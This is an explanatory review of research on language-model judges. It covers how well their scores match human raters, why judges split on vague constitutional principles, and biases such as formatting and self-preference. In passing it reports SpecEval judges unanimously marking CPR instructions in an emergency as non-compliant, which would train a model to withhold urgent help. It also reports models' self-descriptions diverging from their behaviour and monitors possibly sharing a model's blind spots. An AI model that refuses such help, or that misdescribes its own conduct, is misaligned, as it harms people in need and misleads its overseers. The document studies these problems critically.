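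To compare the judge with a person fairly, the researchers hold out one of the three raters and measure how well that person's scores and the judge's scores each correlate with the average of the other two raters. They repeat this with each rater held out in turn. On task quality, the correlation is about 0.55 for the held-out person and about 0.49 for the judge.

Mukherjee and colleagues could not do this with the health benchmark, because its published data pools the ratings of 15 annotators without identifying who gave which. Its results look the worst in the study. The 14 off-the-shelf judges had an average correlation of 0.180 with one another and only 0.093 with the human ratings. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. But the data can't show whether two of the annotators would have agreed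 with each other any better than that.

### Angles and the spread of scores

The "geometry" in the title comes from treating a judge's scores for 1,182 answers as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions, one for each answer. A person's scores form another arrow. Once the average is subtracted from each set of scores, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows equals the correlation between the scores, ignoring its sign. An angle of 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. On a single rubric, the angle therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlation.

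With the matched reference, the judges' average angle was 60.7° on task quality, against 56.4° for a held-out person. The gap was wider on linguistic acceptability (75.4° against 64.4°) and hallucinations (73.1° against 63.8°). The best single judge did slightly better than a held-out person on task quality, but no judge did on the other two rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues also shuffled the human scores 500 times to estimate the angle expected by chance, which averaged nearly 89°. Every judge had a smaller angle than every shuffle on all three rubrics, so the judges follow people to some extent even where they do worst.

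The arrow picture is more useful for separating two problems that are easy to confuse. An arrow's length shows how spread out the scores are, and its direction shows which answers score higher. A judge that gives almost everything full marks has a short arrow, but that arrow could still point the same way as a person's.

The judges' scores were more bunched together than people's. Their standard deviation was 73% of a person's on linguistic acceptability, 78% on hallucinations and 69% on task quality. Bunching was worst on task quality, where judges agreed with people most, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Stretching the judges' scores to fit the human distribution changed the angles on this benchmark by at most 0.13°.

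### Training and pooling

Training judges on human ratings did little to correct the direction of their scores on the health benchmark. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) on 5,683 human ratings, then trained them further on 2,935 human preferences between pairs of answers. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% of the human spread to 108%, but the angle stayed at 87–88°, and the average correlation with people rose only from 0.081 to 0.132.

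They also split each change in scores into components. At most 3.5% of the change, measured by squared length, turned the model's scores toward the human scores. The rest exaggerated the model's existing ranking or moved its scores in directions unrelated to that ranking or the human scores.

For Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, showing the judge a few human-rated examples in its prompt worked at least as well as training. With examples, Sarvam-M's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.106 to 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples. Aya Expanse's rose only from 0.011 to 0.019 with examples, but training raised it to 0.107. All of these results depend on the merged human ratings. If those ratings are very noisy, even an excellent judge would have a low correlation with them, and training may have had little to learn from.

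The other common remedy is to pool judges. The next table shows the average angle to the matched reference on the second benchmark for one judge, for the averaged scores of two or five judges, and for Mukherjee and colleagues' projection of an unlimited pool of similar judges.

| Rubric | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Projected limit | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
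| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

On task quality, two model judges together do better than one person. On the other rubrics, adding more judges helps a lot at first and then stops helping, because averaging their scores removes the errors they make independently but not the ones they share.

The table compares a group of judges with a single person, which makes the remaining gaps look small. If five more people rated linguistic acceptability, and agreed with the original raters as well as those raters agree with one another, the average of their scores would be at about 52° by the same kind of calculation as before, much better than the five judges' 67.6°. A developer who can afford only one human rater per answer might still reasonably prefer five judges for hallucinations, where they come within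 two degrees of one person.

### How subjective were the subjective rubrics?

None of this is direct evidence about kindness or even-handedness. Linguistic acceptability depends on a native speaker's ear, so a model with a weak grasp of Odia could judge it badly even if it shared the human raters' values. Hallucination is usually hard to check rather than contested, since a patient person can look up whether a claim is true. Task quality can't be entirely checkable, because people's ratings of it had a correlation of only 0.474, so the comparison is between one somewhat more checkable rubric and two somewhat less checkable ones.

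The comparison also includes only one checkable rubric, and only three people rated each answer. The results vary a lot by language. The judge–judge correlation exceeded the judge–human correlation by 0.227 in Bengali but by 0.005 in Telugu. Mukherjee and colleagues say that noisy labels, ambiguous items and the models' unfamiliarity with the material could contribute to the difference between rubrics.

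Some of their health examples come closer to a contested criterion. In one, a user asks in Kannada how to complain about a local health centre that demands money. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the models emphasize detailed instructions for filing a complaint, whereas people also want the answer to recognize that the user depends on the centre and may fear retaliation. The disagreement here is about what makes an answer helpful. But the researchers hand-picked only four such examples and present them as illustrations rather than evidence.

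### Studies that find human-level judges

Other researchers report model judges that agree with people on plainly subjective material. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as security and independence. GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 6 for how much its author seemed to hold a given value as a guiding principle, and from −2 to +2 for its attitude to that value. Three students rated a sample of 150 responses in the same way.

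On the first scale, the average correlation was 0.748 between GPT-4o and a student and 0.760 between two students. On the attitude scale, the averages were 0.735 and 0.763. Each correlation is between two individual raters, so the comparison is fair. The sample is small and the students all studied data science, but this is still good evidence that a model judge can agree with people on this task about as closely as they agree with each other.

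In this task, though, the judge describes a response rather than evaluating it. In the benefit-fraud example, people who disagree about whether Response C is good advice would probably all agree that it puts enforcing the rules ahead of protecting the friend. A judge could detect this as reliably as any person, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the response "avoids harm to others". Mukherjee's judges had to rate how good an answer was, which may partly explain why they did worse.

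Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*. They used judge models to score emotional-support conversations by 49 models on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. They report that an ensemble of five judges from different model families reaches a rank correlation of about 0.84, "at or above" a human ceiling of about 0.45.

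This comparison is uneven because the 0.84 is for a group of judges, whose individual figures ran from 0.47 to 0.63. The Spearman–Brown formula, $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ raters who correlate with one another at $r$. By this formula, five people who correlate at 0.45 would have a pooled reliability of about 0.80, so pooling alone could account for nearly all of the judges' apparent advantage.

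More importantly, neither figure measures agreement between judges and people. Huang and colleagues compared the two on a separate collection of support conversations and found a rank correlation of about 0.40. Kendall's tau, which handles tied ratings better, was only 0.15. Tau is usually lower, but not by this much. They acknowledge that their checks do not replace a human study using the same rubric.

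Judge models can also agree with people more closely on models' average scores than on individual responses. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The judge's average scores for the five models broadly rose and fell with the human averages, but differed a lot in size. On individual excerpts, the judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness often didn't match the human ratings, especially when the speaker's meaning was nuanced or not literal. Some of this mismatch may have arisen because the people rated how well each interpretation preserved nuance, while the judge had no such criterion. The researchers recommend using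 judge models to screen out poor models rather than to replace human raters.

### Agreement with models' descriptions of themselves

Zhang and colleagues also validated GPT-4o by comparing its ratings of the ten models' answers with the models' self-ratings on a standard values questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.874. This is weaker support than the comparison with students, because a judge's ratings could agree with a model's self-ratings even where people would rate the model differently.

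Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible case of judge models following human judgement less closely when nothing can be checked. Contreras asked 25 models to rate themselves on 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models. Three judge models rated every response on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

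Judge models and people agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. On responsiveness, which is roughly how far a model behaves like a good, engaged assistant, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked those self-ratings only against judge models would have thought them reasonably accurate.

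Noisier human ratings could be part of the explanation, since each model's score rested on a median of 37 of them, but Contreras estimates that correcting for noise in both self-ratings and human ratings would raise the correlation between them only to about 0.26. The link between self-ratings and judges also remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

Even so, the evidence is thin. The difference between the self–judge correlation (0.53) and the self–human correlation (0.18) has a p-value of 0.042, uncorrected for multiple tests. If there were no real difference, testing five unrelated traits would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 19% of the time. Contreras also checked whether a single underlying quality could explain all three sets of ratings. If it did, the self–human correlation should be at least about 0.3, the product of the self–judge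 correlation and the judge–human correlation (0.59). The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

In the same data, however, correcting only for noise in the human ratings would raise the judge–human correlation to between 0.78 and 0.95 on four of the five traits. For the fifth, deference, which includes withholding judgement, it would be about 0.45. Most of these traits describe behaviour, like the values in Zhang's study, and judge models did well at describing behaviour in both cases.

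### Correcting for chance

Many developers report raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which a judge and a person give the same verdict, without correcting it for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa, which makes that correction, for 21 judge models. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. The gap was 34 to 41 points for every judge. It averaged 24 points on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with objectively correct answers, and 10 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

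Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. If the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally likely, a judge would agree with people by chance a third of the time, and raw agreement of 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. Norman and colleagues probably excluded comparisons that people had called ties from raw agreement but included them in kappa. With ties included, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. If so, roughly half of the gap comes from excluding ties and half from chance agreement, and both make a published figure of "85% agreement" misleading.

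The audit is more useful for comparing the same judges on two kinds of label. MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench's record which is correct. The table gives kappas for five of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 |
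| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

GPT-4o did worse on correctness than on preference, so an answer that can be checked in principle may still be too hard for a particular judge to check. Across three generations of OpenAI models, agreement with the correct answers nearly doubled, while agreement with people's preferences barely changed. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use.

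GPT-4o already agreed with a person on MT-Bench about as well as another person would, so the flat figures there are not a failure by the newer models. In the original MT-Bench study, people's agreement with one another, with ties included, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45 if all three verdicts are equally likely. A judge that always predicted the majority's preference could probably do somewhat better than that, but no judge could get near 0.88 on labels about which people disagree so often.

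## Do judge models agree on what a principle requires?

Judge models often reach opposite verdicts on the same response under the same principle. They can agree almost perfectly on plain questions, such as whether a chatbot carried out a harmful request, but on some broad principles they agree about as often as they would by chance. Part of this disagreement comes from defensible differences in how judges read a principle, but a lot of it seems to come from principles that don't make clear when they apply and from judges that would change their verdicts if asked again.

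### Five judges and 56 rules

He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and gave them to five judge models: Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. These are mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than today's best. The test cases were 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each one, a judge saw one rule, the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and answered yes or no to whether the response complied. It also gave a confidence figure, but no reasons.

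On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". They disagreed in 86% of conversations on a rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from a shared verdict 13% of the time, the panel would split in about half of all cases, yet any two judges would still agree in 77% of them. He and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the panel splits, using Shannon entropy:

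$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of judges that give verdict $y$. A 5–0 split has an entropy of 0 bits, a 4–1 split has $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.72$, and a 3–2 split has 0.97. A single dissenter therefore raises the entropy to about three-quarters of the maximum for five judges. A rule's score is the average entropy over all conversations.

For the equality rule, the judges' votes had an average entropy of 0.81. Because the judges failed to agree in 94% of conversations, this implies that they split 3–2 in roughly 53% of conversations and 4–1 in roughly 41%. Five tossed coins would also fail to agree 94% of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83. This similarity doesn't show that the judges answered at random, because two judges that nearly always said yes and three that nearly always said no would produce even more 3–2 splits.

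Such a pattern would be easy to explain, because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. A judge that reads the rule literally could score the response as a violation because it recognizes no rights, while another could score it as compliant because nothing in it conflicts with equality. The two judges might interpret equality the same way and differ only on whether failing to mention it counts as a violation.

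The original principles largely avoided this problem by asking which of two responses did better. He et al. turned them into requirements for a single response, which probably increased disagreement. They also point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to a given case.

### Broad and narrow readings

Courts have interpreted vague rules for centuries, and He and colleagues borrowed twelve interpretive instructions from American law. The Narrow instruction is for the judge model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, as textualist lawyers do. The Broad instruction is to consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted to achieve.

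Narrow and broad readings of a principle can easily conflict. On a narrow reading of "avoid harm to others", Response C in the benefit-fraud example fails, because losing an income is a harm. On a broad reading it passes, because the designer probably wanted to stop chatbots from helping people hurt one another, and reporting fraud hardly counts as that.

The other ten instructions adapt canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes, from a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under Negative Implication, for instance, a list is complete, so the rule doesn't cover anything the list leaves out. Omitted Case forbids stretching a rule to situations it doesn't address. Under Surplus Meaning, the interpreter assumes that every word adds something, and under Harmonization, the interpreter looks for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible.

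To find out how the judges read rules by default, the researchers took the conversations where the Broad and Narrow instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the judge gave without any instruction. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average. Broad readings completely dominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks, but most of the judges preferred narrow ones for a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. A developer who doesn't say how broadly to read the rules may therefore get a broad reading of one and a narrow reading of another.

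Next, the researchers tested whether giving all five judges the same instruction made them agree more. They used 5,000 conversations and the five rules with the most disagreement. The table shows the average entropy with no instruction, with an instruction called Consistent Usage, and with whichever of the twelve instructions worked best.

| Rule | No instruction | Consistent Usage | Best instruction |
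|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.40 (Broad or Harmonization) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 (Harmonization) |

The instructions helped, but the judges were still far from agreeing. Even an entropy of 0.40 means they split in at least 41% of conversations. No instruction was best for every rule, and some slightly increased disagreement. For the rule about human control, Omitted Case raised the entropy from 0.64 to 0.67.

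The results in the Consistent Usage column cast doubt on how much the legal canons themselves helped. Under this canon, a term repeated within a rule keeps the same meaning throughout. Each of the five rules is a single sentence that repeats no important term, so the instruction should have made almost no difference. Yet on four of the five rules, it produced about half to two-thirds as much improvement as the best instruction. Unlike the plain prompt, the prompts with instructions also included a warning that many rules contain ambiguities. Much of the benefit may have come from that warning or from the longer prompt.

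### Disagreement between judges and between readings

The researchers also gave all twelve instructions to one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, and measured the entropy across its twelve verdicts. If judges disagree because they interpret rules differently, a single judge told to vary its interpretation should change its verdict on the same rules that split the panel, but the results for four rules suggest otherwise.

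| Rule | Conversations where the five judges split | Entropy across twelve readings by one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 94% | below 0.19 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 86% | below 0.19 |
| Oppose torture and slavery | 24% | 0.30 |
| Respect freedom of thought | 21% | 0.29 |

The panel disagreed most about the equality rule, but the single judge, Qwen2.5, gave some of its most stable judgments on it. Even the few instructions that He and colleagues picked to maximize disagreement among its judgments gave an entropy of only 0.029. Qwen2.5 apparently interpreted the rule in much the same way whichever canon it was given. The other judges may have been just as consistent in an opposite interpretation. On the torture and freedom rules, the models disagreed little with each other, but Qwen2.5's judgments varied a fair amount between readings.

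So a developer who wants to know how much a principle leaves open to interpretation can't rely on either test alone. Running one judge under many instructions would have made the equality rule look exceptionally clear.

### Rewriting the rules

A developer can also change the rule itself. He et al. took five rules with high entropy across the twelve readings and collected conversations in which at least four of the twelve verdicts went against the majority. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, then proposed new wordings. In the simpler method, it wrote ten versions per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy and stopped when the gain fell below 0.01. In the other method, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based 80% on agreement among the twelve readings and 20% on character-level similarity to the original text.

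On 5,000 new conversations, the best rewrites lowered the entropy of the verdicts from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that the response "must not promote or condone" it, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. One dissenter among twelve verdicts gives a conversation an entropy of 0.41, so an average of 0.027 means that the verdicts differed in at most about 7% of conversations.

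However, the two versions require different things. A history answer that describes torture without comment breaks the first but satisfies the second. The second is much easier to satisfy, since hardly any response to an ordinary question promotes torture. Any rule that almost every response passes, or almost every response fails, will have an entropy near zero, even a trivial rule that a response must contain words.

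Seven people checked whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning. A majority approved each of the five rewrites from a model trained on all five rules together, although its rewrite of the torture rule averaged only 0.43 on a scale from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). A majority approved only one of the five rewrites from the simpler method, which turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a demand for an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

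Turning duties into prohibitions, as three of the five best rewrites did, may also make a judge's choices match people's less often. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles on 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. A judge model chose between the same responses using one principle at a time. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", had 27% higher odds of a match than negatively worded ones. This is a modest effect, equivalent to raising the match rate from 55% to about 61%.

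Many prohibitions probably matched people's choices poorly because they were irrelevant to the choice. Principles against giving financial advice or building a relationship with the user matched only about 51% of the time. If neither response gives financial advice, a principle against it gives no reason to prefer either one.

The pattern reversed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's principles, then had a judge compare its responses with the untrained version's under each principle. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negatively worded, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positively worded. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 29% on universal equality. The researchers suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals. But the same small model, Llama 3 8B,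 judged every comparison, so the results could partly reflect which principles the judge was able to apply. The training conversations were also about avoiding harm, which would favour prohibitions.

### Newer judges and plainer criteria

Weak judges alone do not explain the disagreements in the study by He and colleagues. Two of the study's five judges, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, also rated 140 responses in *Unpredictable Safety* (2026). The two models agreed on whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request for 94.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.90. They gave the same harmfulness score to only 63% of responses, though nearly all of their scores were within a point of each other.

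*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that agreement between judges depends on the criterion. Judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another, especially about cultural sensitivity.

Newer judges can agree very closely when they rank whole models. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on the work of a magistrate, four judges including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus produced almost the same ranking, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical. But judges that agree on averages can still disagree about single answers, as human raters can.

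*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), the closest recent counterpart to the work of He and colleagues, used principles that a model had inferred from people's preferences. Unlike the earlier study, it separates the question of whether a principle applies to a pair of responses from the question of which response it favors. In 82.8% of cases, different models agreed on whether the principle applied. When they agreed that it did, they chose the same response 72.2% of the time.

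The same model, asked repeatedly, agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on the first question and 80.5% on the second. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in interpretation. But two runs of one model also chose different responses in 19.5% of cases, 70% as often as two different models did (27.8%). Some of this inconsistency may come from real ambiguity, if the model interprets the principle differently each time. Even so, a developer who runs each judge once will mistake much of it for a difference between judges.

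### Scenarios that force a choice between values

Most ordinary conversations don't test a principle very hard. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, created scenarios that do. From 3,307 values that Claude expresses in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. For each request, they also produced two versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. In one scenario, a user who is about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The full set has more than 410,000 scenarios.

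Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed the twelve responses on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the two values' figures, and counted 1.5 or more as high. Six responses at 2 and six at 5 would just reach that threshold. Over 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

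The researchers then asked whether disagreement among models points to faults in a specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read OpenAI's full Model Spec and decided by majority whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five models failed to comply in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. A finer breakdown by level of disagreement put the rate at 0.7% for the lowest level and 9.7% for the highest.

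The argument is that if five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response. This seems right for some scenarios. When a user has a plausible research purpose for risky information, providing it can violate the Spec's safety principles, and refusing can violate its instruction to assume good intentions. But at least one model passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios, so the Spec usually allowed some answer. The figures also depend heavily on how the judges' votes are counted. In the top band, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

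The judges agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.42 over 5,000 responses. Claude objected to 48.1% of the responses, Gemini to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5%. Claude's greater strictness doesn't fully explain this, because o3 must also have objected to some responses that Claude passed, about 10% of the total. Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict but still disagreed on 23%, about half of the time in each direction, so adjusting the judges' thresholds would not remove such disagreements.

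These judges gave reasons, and in some disagreements both sides had good ones. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. According to o3, this was acceptable because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, but Claude judged it factually unreliable because it left out two well-established theories. In another case, a chatbot refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini approved of the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, but Claude considered it a violation because the Spec lets users transform material they supply.

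A third dispute, over whether a simplified example of a bank's lending model needed a financial disclaimer, looks much easier to settle with one more sentence in the Spec. Zhang and colleagues say they checked the disagreements and found that most came from differences in interpretation rather than from judges overlooking something.

### Strict and lenient judges

Differences in strictness can matter even when judges broadly agree. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three judges and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient. Their compliance scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09. Anthropic scored only 0.057 higher than OpenAI, so a published compliance score means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it.

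Human ratings did not show which judge was right. Three people labelled 60 of the responses, and the kappas between pairs of them were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the large share of compliant responses, which can keep kappa near 0 even when raters usually agree. But that imbalance also means the labels contain very little information about where the boundary between compliant and non-compliant responses should be.

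### Is disagreement a defect?

He and colleagues see divergent verdicts mainly as a fault to reduce. American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness, partly because officials could otherwise enforce it arbitrarily. Where a law leaves room for interpretation, judges publish reasons, follow precedent and face appeals. Language model training has no equivalent safeguards. If five model judges split 3–2 on a rule, the trained model's behaviour may depend on which judge the developer happened to use. The researchers' complaint is reasonable even if both verdicts are defensible, because users with similar requests should not get different treatment by accident. The researchers accept that ambiguity is sometimes useful and that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule will be read as its writer intended.

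In a direct reply to this work, Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat disagreement between judges as a sign that reasonable people could defend more than one moral position. When judges split in 85% of cases over humanity's benefit, they argue, the rule leaves a moral choice to the model, and rewriting the rule until the split disappears would hide that choice. They add that it might be worse if every judge had agreed, because one reading would then look like the only correct one. A more detailed rubric may not help much, since a rubric for political bias may rely on phrases like "legitimate viewpoints".

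The 85% figure is weak evidence for their view. The judges gave no reasons, and they had to decide whether a response indicates "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is an odd criterion for a pancake recipe. We can learn little about competing ideas of the good of humanity from a split over that recipe. To show that a disagreement reflects several defensible positions, someone has to find a defensible argument for each verdict. The disputes over the science curriculum and the Holocaust account meet this condition, so the study by Zhang and colleagues would have been better evidence for Gur-Arieh and colleagues to use.

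*SpecEval* illustrates their warning about unanimity. A user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, that an ambulance was on its way and that nobody there knew CPR. Three chatbots explained how to perform it. All the judges marked all three responses as non-compliant, because OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm also called for a disclaimer and only generic advice. The researchers believe that the judges applied the statement literally and missed its purpose. The unanimous verdict lowered the scores without the disagreement that might have led someone to look at the case, and in training it would have taught a model to withhold the instructions.

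Even a contested principle has many easy cases, so unanimity among judge models is not generally a bad sign. Their agreement is misleading when careful people would have disagreed, or when a rule's wording works against its purpose, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether either is true.

Another objection to Gur-Arieh and colleagues is that someone has to settle what a rule means before anyone can apply it. The user with the fraudulent friend will get one answer, and a developer can't train a chatbot both to give Response C and to avoid it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues largely concede this, saying that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. They object to ambiguity collapse because nobody can identify, question or appeal against the choice. A developer who decides that "harm" includes a friend's lost income, and publishes the decision with reasons, has settled the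 rule openly. If the judges then all apply that definition, their agreement is real.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a judge's score, unlike a chatbot's answer, doesn't have to be definite. If a panel of judges splits 3–2, a developer can report the split. Constitutional AI already used probabilities as training labels, and the developer could use the 0.6 from that split in the same way. Legislators, too, often choose a loose standard over a precise rule and leave hard cases until they know more about them.

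Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation method in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and posts with inconsistent verdicts go back to the people who write the policy. This would be impractical with the rules as He and colleagues first tested them, because a developer who flagged every split among the five judges would have to review 94% of conversations under the equality rule. Most of those reviews would probably be about whether the rule applied. It makes more sense to first ask the judges whether a rule is relevant, run each judge more than once, and rewrite the rules that cause needless confusion. Fewer splits would remain, and they would be much more likely to involve a choice that a named person should make and explain.

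## How much of a score comes from the judge's own leanings?

*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) found that judges were consistent with themselves but hardly agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.042. Part of each score must therefore come from the judge.

Some of a judge's leanings are preferences for things unrelated to the principle, such as length, bullet points, or a style like its own. Researchers can measure a preference for bullet points by adding them to a response and comparing the scores. A judge can also have values that affect how it applies the principle. For example, a judge that gives a lot of weight to enforcing rules may rate Response C, which tells the user to report the friend today, as doing little harm. To measure how far such values distort a score, researchers first have to decide what score an undistorted judge would give.

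### Length, formatting, position and self-preference

A developer who suspects that a judge likes bullet points can turn Response B into a list without changing its advice, then score both versions. In a simple model, the judge's score for a response $x$ is

$$S(x) = q(x) + \beta f(x) + e$$

where $q(x)$ is how well the judge thinks the response meets the principle, $f(x)$ is 1 for a list and 0 for plain text, and $e$ is random error. Both versions have the same $q$, so the average difference over many responses estimates $\beta$, the bonus for being a list. The developer can subtract it, or strip out the formatting before judging. Nobody needs to know how well Response B respects the user's autonomy, only that bullet points shouldn't affect the answer.

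Someone has to decide that the feature is irrelevant, and this is usually easy, but not always. A bulleted reply to a grieving user can seem cold, so a judge may be right to score it lower on kindness.

In recent measurements, formatting mattered much more than position. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly towards formatted text over plain text, but a position bias of at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that can't tell which answer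 is right may pick its own wrong answer for that reason alone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. That removed 98.76% of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured themselves on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that among the 20 models studied in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the more capable ones were no less biased towards themselves and sometimes more so.

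Self-preference is even harder to isolate when the principles being judged are contested. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, earlier researchers used tasks with verifiable answers to separate harmful self-preference from cases where a model's own family had produced the better answer. Judgments of kindness can't be checked this way. A model that values candour will tend to write candid answers and, as a judge, to give candid answers high scores. It would prefer its own answers even if someone rewrote them in another model's style, and in doing so it would be applying its values consistently.

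### Judges with different characters

Training a judge to have a different character can change its scores. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories, and their scores varied with their character, so the stories' quality and formatting can't explain the variation.

The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, so a developer who avoids self-preference by using another company's model as the judge may remove a small effect and leave a larger one. Garg worries that the best monitor for a model may be one built on the same base model, which could share that model's values and blind spots. In these tests, sharing a family did not even help a judge recognize the character of a story's author.

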